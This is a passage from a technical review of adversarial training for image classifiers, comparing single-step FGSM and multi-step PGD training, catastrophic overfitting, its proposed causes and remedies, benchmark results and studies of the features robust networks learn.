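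One reason extra steps stop helping is that PGD can cycle. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran it for up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 on 12 robust networks. Without momentum, each step depends only on the current point, so once PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same path forever.

In the simplest cycle, the attack jumps between two points on the edge of the box, while the peak it is climbing towards lies outside. On eight of the networks, the attack had entered a cycle within 33 to 88 steps, depending on the network, for half of the images that resisted it. On the other four, this took hundreds of steps or did not happen within the limit. Successful attacks typically needed only two or three steps.

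Doldo and colleagues then used the saved steps to restart PGD from a random point whenever it entered a cycle. On seven CIFAR networks, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. They put the gap to AutoAttack at up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100, so the extra starts closed little of it.

Changing the loss helps more. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several loss functions using a 100-step search. Croce and Hein had found that the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero when a network is very confident. Yu and colleagues add that rounding errors can also distort nonzero gradients. Before every step, they rescale the scores using the current gap between the two highest, so that the gradient stays large.

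On 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 defences, PGD with the rescaled loss came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack. With plain cross-entropy, the gap was between 1.2 and 3.4 points on 13 of those 14. On the other of those 14, apparent accuracy was 79.1% with plain cross-entropy and 40.1% with the rescaled loss. These results suggest that PGD's failures to find adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 come mostly from the loss it maximizes, not from too few steps or restarts.

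The 15 defences include the network that Wong and colleagues trained with one step and a random start. Its gap under plain cross-entropy was 2.5 points, in the same range as those of networks trained with multiple steps. By this test, single-step training had not made its gradients unusually misleading.

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied TRADES, a multi-step method that weights clean accuracy and robustness separately in its training loss. Some runs produced networks with far higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack, possibly because of gradient masking. Small batches, large learning rates and datasets with more classes made this more likely.

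On MNIST, Yu and colleagues' rescaled loss barely changed the results, and gaps of up to several points from AutoAttack remained. The search itself seems inadequate there, which is consistent with the benefit Mądry and colleagues saw from restarts.

### Comparison with the exact answer

Given enough time, a solver can either find an adversarial example for a small network or prove that none exists. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches between zero and positive output. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) represents each switch with a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The solver rules out most combinations of these values in advance, then searches the rest.

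The table shows the share of MNIST test images for which PGD and the solver each found an adversarial example. The four networks have the same small convolutional design. Tjeng and colleagues took them from work on provable robustness, where training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on attacked images.

| Budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Found by PGD | Exact |
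|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.4, 16% of the images on which PGD failed were still vulnerable. PGD's error was smaller on a PGD-trained network with two hidden layers at a budget of 0.1, where PGD found 9.03% of images vulnerable and the solver found 9.74%.

Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss adversarial examples when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the perturbation budget. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight that withstood 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. An exact solver found a perturbation in a corner of the allowed box that made the model classify the eight as a two.

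*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) measures how close a pool of strong attacks comes to the nearest adversarial example, as found by the solver of Tjeng and colleagues. The attacks' examples were on average 4.1% farther from the original input than the nearest ones on MNIST and 2.2% farther on CIFAR-10. Strong attacks therefore come close to the worst case on networks small enough for the solver to check. The solver cannot test whether this holds for the much larger networks in most adversarial training studies.

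### From a finished network back to its training

These measurements describe a network's loss after training, and the same training method can produce very different losses at different times. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained one wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and another with PGD. After training, the PGD network's loss rose steadily as they increased the size of the FGSM perturbation, but the FGSM network's loss did not.

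Early in training, after 4,000 weight updates, FGSM and PGD raised the FGSM-trained network's loss by similar amounts. After 60,000 updates, PGD raised it far more than FGSM did. For the PGD-trained network, the difference between the two attacks was small at both times. Examining only the final FGSM-trained network would reveal its curved loss, but not whether the curvature was there from the start or developed later.

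A smooth loss doesn't identify the more robust network either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with PGD-20, once at a budget of 0.1 and once at 0.2. During attacks with a budget of 0.1, the average cosine between successive gradients at the first step was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, which indicates a smoother loss for the former. But the network trained at 0.2 was more robust, with 68.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.2, against 8.4% for the other.

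Durgule also notes that the two had similar average losses under attack (0.39 and 0.44) despite this large difference in robustness. That comparison is less informative because the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two accuracies were also similar (73.0% and 75.3%).

Comparing two finished networks does not isolate the effect of the number of attack steps either. The training methods usually also differ in step size and random start, and the FGSM training that Vivek and Babu describe typically leaves half of each batch clean, while their PGD training perturbs every image.

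## Training runs in which one factor is changed

Researchers test whether the number of attack steps affects the trained network by training the same network several times and changing one part of the attack between runs, such as its starting point, step size or number of steps. They ran most of these experiments to explain catastrophic overfitting.

### What a collapsed network looks like

The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM is a typical collapsed network. It classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly but no PGD examples. It also showed label leaking, meaning that its accuracy was higher on FGSM examples than on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues attribute label leaking to the regular pattern of a one-step attack.

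The attack may instead have become so weak that it helps the network. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu found that some perturbations computed during single-step training lower the loss instead of raising it, and they call the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples. A network with many of them is more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, even if it does not recognise any pattern in the perturbation. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a few of these examples already exist before the collapse.

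There is some evidence for each explanation. Tramèr and colleagues showed that even undefended networks easily classify single-step examples computed on a defended one, which suggests that the attack is weak. LIET, one of the strongest single-step training methods, limits the collapse by removing label information during training, which supports the other explanation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, liken the collapse to a backdoor, a trigger pattern in the input that a network has learned to respond to. Both explanations could be right, since a pattern that the network recognises would also lower its loss.

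In catastrophic overfitting, a network overfits to the attack rather than to its training images. Wong and colleagues saw accuracy under PGD drop to 0% even on the training images, whereas ordinary overfitting leaves a network accurate on those images and inaccurate on others.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM for 30 epochs. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack was almost as strong as the multi-step one.

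### The random start and the length of the perturbation

Wong and colleagues varied the starting point and step size of the training attack while keeping the perturbation budget at 8/255. They tested each network with a PGD attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training attack on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Start from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
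| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

At a step of 8/255, starting from any point other than the image itself prevented the collapse, even when the starting perturbation was left over from unrelated images. PGD-7 was 4.6 points ahead of the best single-step run in Wong and colleagues' table, although they describe FGSM training with a random start as being as effective as PGD training. PGD-7 took 69 minutes to train, and the single-step run took 12. The gap was smaller on MNIST, where at a budget of 0.3 the FGSM network kept 88.8% accuracy under PGD and the PGD network kept 89.9%. At a budget of 0.1, the two were about equally robust when checked with an exact solver, at 96.8% and 96.7%.

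Wong and colleagues suggested that training needs perturbations from the whole box. Plain FGSM produces only corners of the box, where every pixel has moved by exactly ε. A random start followed by a step of 2ε also produces only corners, because even a pixel that starts at −ε reaches +ε. Both attacks led to collapse, which made the explanation plausible.

To test whether training only on corners is harmful, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD-10 as usual and then moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the box. Over five runs, the network's accuracy under a strong PGD attack averaged 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Training only on corners is therefore harmless when several gradient steps have chosen the corner.

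Their own explanation, that the random start shortens the perturbation, rests on a short calculation. Take a pixel that the attack raises. It starts at a uniformly random point between −ε and ε, moves up by α, and stops at ε if the step would take it further. Averaging the square of its final change over all starting points gives

mean squared change = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

provided that the direction of the step does not depend on the start. The square root of this quantity, multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values, is an upper bound on the perturbation's average ℓ2 length. For α = ε the root is 0.82ε. For the recommended α = 1.25ε it is 0.89ε, or about 7/255, and for α = 2ε it is exactly ε, the same as for FGSM. The formula thus gives no benefit at the step size where Wong and colleagues saw the random start fail.

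FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as FGSM with a random start, as expected if perturbation length is what matters. In runs stopped early to avoid the collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.4% with the shorter step, 45.6% with the random start, and 36.4% with the full step of 8/255. The shorter step also gave robust networks without early stopping.

A shorter step makes FGSM training more stable by weakening the attack, but training still fails at larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the network again ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. At 16/255, even with early stopping, FGSM training with a random start reached 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 training.

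The length explanation fits N-FGSM, a later single-step method, less well. Pan and Yao describe it as drawing its random start from a range wider than the budget and adjusting the step size to match. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note in *SORA* that it also drops the clipping. Without clipping, noise between −k and k followed by a step of α gives a mean squared change of k²/3 + α², so with a step of ε, any noise makes the perturbation longer than FGSM's. Yet N-FGSM is more stable than the clipped random start. Over three CIFAR-10 runs in Pan and Yao's benchmark, its accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, against 5.3 for the clipped version. Noise probably helps in some way other than by shortening the perturbation.

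### Gradient alignment and a penalty that preserves it

In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked gradient alignment, their measure of local linearity. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch that the network lost its robustness to PGD. The directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations diverged at the same time. In PGD training, alignment declined only gradually.

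Two events that coincide need not be cause and effect, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion intervened on the alignment. Their method, GradAlign, keeps the full FGSM step and adds a penalty to the training loss:

Ω = E [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random point in the box. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and about 1 when they are perpendicular. It depends only on their directions, so making the gradients smaller does not reduce it.

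With the penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any tested budget, up to 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. Its clean accuracy matched that of PGD-10 training, and its robustness came close. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a single step is not harmful in itself, because the attack remained a single full-size step and only the shape of the loss changed. However, penalizing the network's gradients may also improve robustness directly, so some of the gain may not come from a more accurate attack.

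The penalty made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, because the weight update has to differentiate a quantity that already contains a gradient, which requires a second backward pass through the first.

In the same experiments, PGD-2 training, with two steps of ε/2, also collapsed on CIFAR-10, though at larger budgets than FGSM training. Adding the GradAlign penalty to PGD-2 prevented the collapse at 16/255 and improved robustness. More steps therefore raise the budget at which training fails, and PGD-10 stayed stable over the range of budgets tested.

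On ImageNet, FGSM training was stable at the usual budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this difference may be due to chance.

The alignment also falls slightly before the robustness does. Teymourian and colleagues measure a closely related quantity, the cosine between the gradient the attack uses and the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already computes both gradients, so the measurement adds almost no computation. For small steps, the gap between the cosine and 1 grows with the square of the step size and with the curvature of the loss along the step. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to fall at about batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and accuracy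 under PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. This order would be expected if lost linearity causes the collapse, but 50 batches is a short lead, and something earlier could have caused both.

The collapse depends on the training data as well as the attack. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) sorts the CIFAR-10 training images by the size of their loss gradients and trains a separate network on each group, using FGSM with a random start. As the step size grew, the networks trained on the large-gradient groups collapsed first. Ortiz-Jimenez et al., in *Catastrophic Overfitting Can Be Induced with Discriminative Non-Robust Features*, caused the collapse at much smaller perturbation budgets than usual by adding easily learned features to the images. Mehouachi and Jabari, in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, observed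 that with small perturbations the collapse occurs mostly under an ℓ∞ limit and seldom under an ℓ2 limit.

### Weak spots between the image and the attack

Low alignment means that the loss is curved, but it does not show where the harmful perturbations are. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked for them on the straight line from an image to its FGSM example. A collapsed network often classified both ends correctly but misclassified points in between. Kim et al. call this decision boundary distortion.

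Distortion is measured on the images that a network classifies correctly both before and after the full FGSM perturbation. It is the share of these images that the network gets wrong at some smaller fraction of the same perturbation. The measurement used 100 points along the line from each original image to its fully perturbed version.

Kim and colleagues tracked this measure through 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 training with FGSM and a random start. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when robustness to PGD-7 disappeared. Around epoch 45 the distortion vanished and the robustness returned. The network collapsed again shortly after epoch 70 and did not recover. Under PGD-2 and TRADES training at the same budget, distortion stayed at zero throughout.

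During the collapse, the average PGD-7 perturbation became smaller because harmful points now lay well inside the box. The loss gradient grew to about 35 times its earlier size. Both changes are consistent with a loss that is high near the image and low at the distance where training had been pushing it down.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the fixed size of the perturbation causes the collapse, not its direction. Their method still uses a single gradient, but it tests several points along the FGSM line and trains on the nearest one that the network misclassifies, or on the full perturbation if there is none. Testing each point requires a forward pass but no gradient. The method prevented the collapse, and the network reached nearly 100% accuracy under PGD-7 on the training images.

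The experiment with PGD perturbations moved to corners limits this conclusion, because those perturbations also had a fixed size, ε for every pixel, and training on them was stable. A fixed size seems to be dangerous only when the direction comes from one gradient, since the weights can then lower the loss at a predictable point without lowering it along the rest of the line. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the problem more broadly to perturbations that are large and vary too little in size or direction.

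The paper that introduces the SORA training method describes a narrow form of protection called epsilon overfitting. A network was trained with FGSM at 8/255 until it collapsed, and the test images were then moved along the FGSM direction by different amounts. Accuracy was unexpectedly high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. In the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. SORA draws a random step size for every pixel, with an upper limit that shrinks when the loss becomes more curved.

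### Weight drift

To study the collapse through the model's weights, Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and their exponential moving average, a running average in which older weights count for less and less. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs with different random seeds.

In the 100 batches between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the first one after it, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Measured at shorter intervals, this cosine declined for 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. With averaged weights, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

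Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and computed a fresh training attack at each point. Along each of 12 such paths, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly in roughly the last third of the path. Pan concludes that the training loss barely constrains the weights in the direction that reduces robustness, so random variation between batches moves them that way and nothing brings them back.

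The images do not all fail together. Of the validation images that the network had resisted, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the typical one, and these were mostly images that the healthy network had classified with a small margin. A second network, trained independently, lost its robustness on the images in a similar order. The change in the weights was spread out as well. When Pan restored the fifth of the weight change where it was most concentrated, accuracy under PGD-10 recovered only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. (In a tiny network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could trace the collapse to one of them.)

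One weak point in the drift account is its claim that the training loss is flat. Pan trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the true class at about 60% instead of 100%. With ten classes, this keeps the loss above roughly 1.5 even for a perfect fit, while blind guessing gives 2.3. A 7.5% change in the loss could therefore be as much as a fifth of that range. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse, which suggests that the training loss fell substantially, so the flatness may depend on how the model is trained.

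The other weak point comes from Pan's attempt to use the theory to repair training. If the weights drift and their average does not, resetting them to the average should undo the damage. Pan built a guard that does this whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. The guard worked for a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. For plain FGSM training, it gave at best 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as an early checkpoint. A version that continuously pulled the weights towards their average ended at 0.0%.

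Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift of plain FGSM training, which eventually pulls the average along. But a bias requires something that pushes the weights in a consistent direction, which random variation alone does not do. Tramèr and colleagues argue that training rewards weights that weaken the attack, which would create such a push. Pan also used plain FGSM training to show the flat path, and Pan's measurements suggest that the push is small compared with the damage it does.

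### Growth of the mixed Hessian

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This term usually means the table of second derivatives of the loss, taken once with respect to a weight and once with respect to a pixel value. Each entry shows how fast the slope for one pixel changes as one weight changes. When the entries are large, a small weight update can redirect the attack.

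Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.02 with respect to some pixel, so FGSM raises that pixel to the upper edge of the perturbation budget. A weight update then lowers one weight by 0.01. If the mixed derivative of the loss for that pixel and weight is 1, the slope falls to 0.01 and FGSM still raises the pixel. If the mixed derivative is 5, the slope falls to −0.03 and FGSM lowers the pixel to the opposite edge of the budget. In that case, a very small change to the network makes the attack on the next batch quite different, and the network has just been trained against the wrong perturbation.

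The proposed remedy is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With this penalty, single-step training matched or exceeded the robustness of multi-step training. The penalty also improved multi-step training. So the problem affects both kinds of training, to different degrees, because the weights also have some influence over a multi-step attack.

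The mixed Hessian and weight drift may be two parts of one process. Drift explains why the weights move in a harmful direction without a visible change in the training loss, and a growing mixed Hessian explains why such a small movement can reverse the attack's direction within 100 batches. The two accounts differ on what starts the collapse. If growth in the mixed Hessian is the cause, it should come before the decline in the attack's direction, so measuring the mixed Hessian at Pan's checkpoints would help to settle this.

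Neither account gives much support to Davchev and colleagues' claim that iterative training works better because it avoids poor local minima. Pan's flat path has no barrier that could trap the weights. Kim and colleagues' network left the collapsed state and returned to it within a single run, using the same attack throughout, which would be unlikely if the weights were trapped. The mixed Hessian describes how quickly the attack changes with the weights, and can be large or small whether or not the weights are near a minimum.

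### Single-step methods that avoid the collapse

If catastrophic overfitting accounts for most of the difference between FGSM and PGD training, single-step methods that avoid it should be about as robust as PGD training. Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, from April 2026, tests this with more than twenty methods in one codebase. All methods train for 100 epochs with the same data, schedule and budget of 8/255. They use a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Results are averages over three runs. The table also includes Pan's later results for the single-step method with the guard, under the same protocol.

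| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, without weight averaging | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 min |
| PGD, with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 min |
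| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| Pan's guarded method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 min |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. The strength of that conclusion depends on which PGD result is used for comparison. Evaluating a running average of the weights adds 6.2 points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, which is more than the gap between averaged PGD and N-FGSM. Pan and Yao apply weight averaging to every method as a standard setting but also list PGD without it, so the fair comparison for the single-step methods is PGD with averaging.

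The earlier single-step methods come close to that network but don't consistently beat it. LIET is 0.5 points behind on CIFAR-10, 0.3 behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.2. It needs a little over a third of the training time on CIFAR-10. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, does well on CIFAR-10 but fails on the other two datasets. GradAlign takes almost as long as PGD on CIFAR-10 and longer on Tiny-ImageNet.

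Pan's guarded method matches averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and beats it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, in roughly half the time. It computes each perturbation from one gradient, so PGD's extra steps are not necessary for this level of robustness. However, much of that robustness comes from the added penalties. The guard never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and Pan tuned the penalty strength separately for each dataset. The margin on CIFAR-100 is small enough that this tuning could account for it.

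A network trained with a single-step attack can also seem more robust than it is when tested with an attack similar to the one used in training. Under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10, LIET reaches 56.0% accuracy and averaged PGD training reaches 54.2%. Under AutoAttack, LIET's accuracy is 6.0 points lower and the PGD network's is 3.7 points lower, which reverses their order. Pan's guarded method reaches about 54.6% under PGD-50 and 4.2 points less under AutoAttack.

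These networks also classify much the same images correctly under attack. Pan recorded which of 500 images each of 16 healthy networks, trained by various methods, still classified correctly under AutoAttack. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.82, where 1 is complete agreement. Much of this agreement arises because some images are hard for any classifier, since a ranking by difficulty without an attack agreed almost as well, at 0.79. For a collapsed network, the correlation was 0.39.

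The table contains fewer collapses than the training runs did because the benchmark measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images after each epoch and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. Pan found catastrophic overfitting in 11 of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs, but the table mostly reports the networks at their best. For example, the plain FGSM network has 69.2% clean accuracy and 37.3% under AutoAttack, similar to the run that Wong and colleagues stopped early (71.1% clean and 38.9% under PGD). The FGSM network that they trained to the end had 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% under PGD.

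Selection does not catch every collapse. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which is consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. Without the guard, Pan's method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs, and the selection rule still picked collapsed networks with 92% clean accuracy and 7.5% under AutoAttack. The guarded version did not collapse in four runs, but Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

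The choice of checkpoint also affects any study that reuses an FGSM-trained network. A study that uses the final network without checking it may be using one that has collapsed. The best checkpoint may come from the first fifth of training, with clean accuracy 13 points below that of an averaged PGD network.

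## Inspection of what the networks learn

Two networks can have the same robust accuracy and still respond to different patterns in an image. To see what a network learns from FGSM or PGD training, researchers examine its filters, record which units each image activates, delete some of its weights, or train it on images in which they have planted patterns. Deleting weights or planting patterns can reveal what causes a network's behavior, but examining filters and activations shows only correlations.

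In these studies, "feature" can mean a filter in the first layer, the set of units that an image activates, the contribution of one unit in the last hidden layer to a class score, or any number computed from an image. Most of the studies compare PGD training with ordinary training, or FGSM training before and after it collapses. Far fewer compare PGD-trained networks with FGSM-trained networks that have not collapsed.

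### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every image:

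E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose two features each have an average agreement of 0.3 with the label. If an attacker can shift the first by 0.1, its agreement falls to 0.2 and it is robust. If the attacker can shift the second by 0.5, its agreement falls to −0.2, so it points to the wrong class and is non-robust. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the loss, while adversarial training discourages use of the second.

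The definition uses the exact worst perturbation, so it does not depend on the number of attack steps. Under this theory, FGSM training should discourage the same features as PGD training wherever a single step finds a perturbation about as harmful as PGD's.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry useful information by perturbing each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then changing its label to that class. To a person, every image in the new set looks mislabelled. When the new classes were random, a network trained on this set classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the new class depended on the true one, so that the visible content of each image consistently indicated the wrong class, accuracy was 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments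 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build images that contain only robust features. They started from an unrelated image and altered it until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of a chosen training image. A network trained normally on these images had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they built the images using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

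This result has held up less well. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on the robust images kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also concludes that robust images are not enough to make a network robust. It adds that non-robust features become largely useless when a network learns without labels, which casts doubt on how general these features are.

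Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on robust images had gone back to using non-robust features. When they used it to build another set of images, they looked like the ones built from an ordinary network. The features a network uses therefore depend on how it processes images as well as on what the images contain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests this may be because many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose. In that case, no dataset could contain the robust features without these non-robust ones.

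Some adversarial examples do not involve predictive features. Crawford and colleagues call them adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. To find these bugs, they tested whether a perturbation also changed the output of four networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seeds. Training on perturbations chosen not to affect those four networks gave 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy in the two relabelling experiments, which is about chance.

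Adversarial training increased the average size of the smallest perturbation that manipulated shared features from about 3/255 to 13/255 in a CIFAR-10 network. It also made small perturbations less likely to expose the network's blind spots. Two networks could share features but have different blind spots, so a comparison of FGSM and PGD training would have to examine blind spots as well as features.

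### Inside PGD-trained networks

Mądry and colleagues inspected their PGD-trained MNIST network, which is small enough to examine filter by filter. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three worked as a threshold on pixel brightness.

Thresholds suit MNIST because most of its pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 0.5) for a pixel value x, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3, so the unit's output stays at zero. A white pixel can fall only to 0.7, so the output stays positive. CIFAR-10 pixels also take all the values in between, so a single threshold would separate them much less cleanly.

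These filters plausibly explain the network's robustness, but finding them does not show that PGD's repeated steps produced them. The FGSM network that Wong and colleagues trained on MNIST with a random start was almost as robust as its PGD counterpart, so inspecting its first layer would be a good test.

In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) study which parts of a network each image activates. A ReLU unit acts as a gate that is either open or closed, and the open gates determine the paths along which an image influences the output. Rao and colleagues use an architecture that computes the gates in a separate, linear part of the network, so each gate switches when an image crosses a flat boundary in the space of images.

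One study trained networks with gates on MNIST, using either ordinary training or 40-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.3. In the PGD-trained network, the gates' boundaries lay farther from the images, and an attack switched fewer gates than in the ordinarily trained network. Disabling the gates with the most distant boundaries sharply lowered both clean and robust accuracy, which is evidence that the network depends on them.

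Rao and colleagues trained networks to separate two digits, then summed the overlap between the active paths of every pair of images from different classes. The table shows the base-2 logarithm of this sum, so an increase of 1 means twice the overlap.

| Digits | Training | Clean with clean | Attacked with attacked | Attacked with clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | PGD | 24.8 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
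| 3 and 8 | Ordinary | 24.6 | 27.1 | 26.9 |
| 1 and 7 | PGD | 22.8 | 25.0 | 23.9 |
| 1 and 7 | Ordinary | 20.0 | 27.3 | 25.8 |
| 1 and 5 | PGD | 22.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| 1 and 5 | Ordinary | 20.4 | 21.0 | 27.2 |

PGD training limited how far an attack could push an image onto the paths of the other class, as the last column shows. For the digits 1 and 7, an attack multiplied the overlap between classes by about 160 in the ordinary network and by about 5 in the PGD-trained one. Rao and colleagues conclude that PGD training creates diverse, non-overlapping subnetworks for the classes. That is broader than their numbers support, because on clean images the overlap was larger in the PGD-trained network for all six digit pairs they list.

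### One filter and one channel

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse of FGSM training to one filter in a simple network with four 3 × 3 filters. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6, in the same way as a deep network.

After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares a pixel with its neighbours. It responds strongly to pixel-level noise and almost not at all to smooth areas. This filter and its outgoing weights had grown much larger than the others. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

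The effect comes from the gates. A filter contributes to the gradient only at the patches of the image where its output is positive. If a network has a single filter and all patches count equally, the alignment between the gradients at an image and at a noisy copy is

alignment = s / √(a · b)

where a is the number of patches that switch the filter on in the original image, b is the number in the noisy copy and s is the number that do so in both. Suppose that there are 100 patches, and that an ordinary filter is on at 50 of them in each image, 48 of which are the same. The alignment is 0.96. The Laplace filter is off almost everywhere on the clean image, but noise turns it on at nearly half the patches. With 2 patches on before, 50 after and both of the original 2 still on, the alignment is 0.2.

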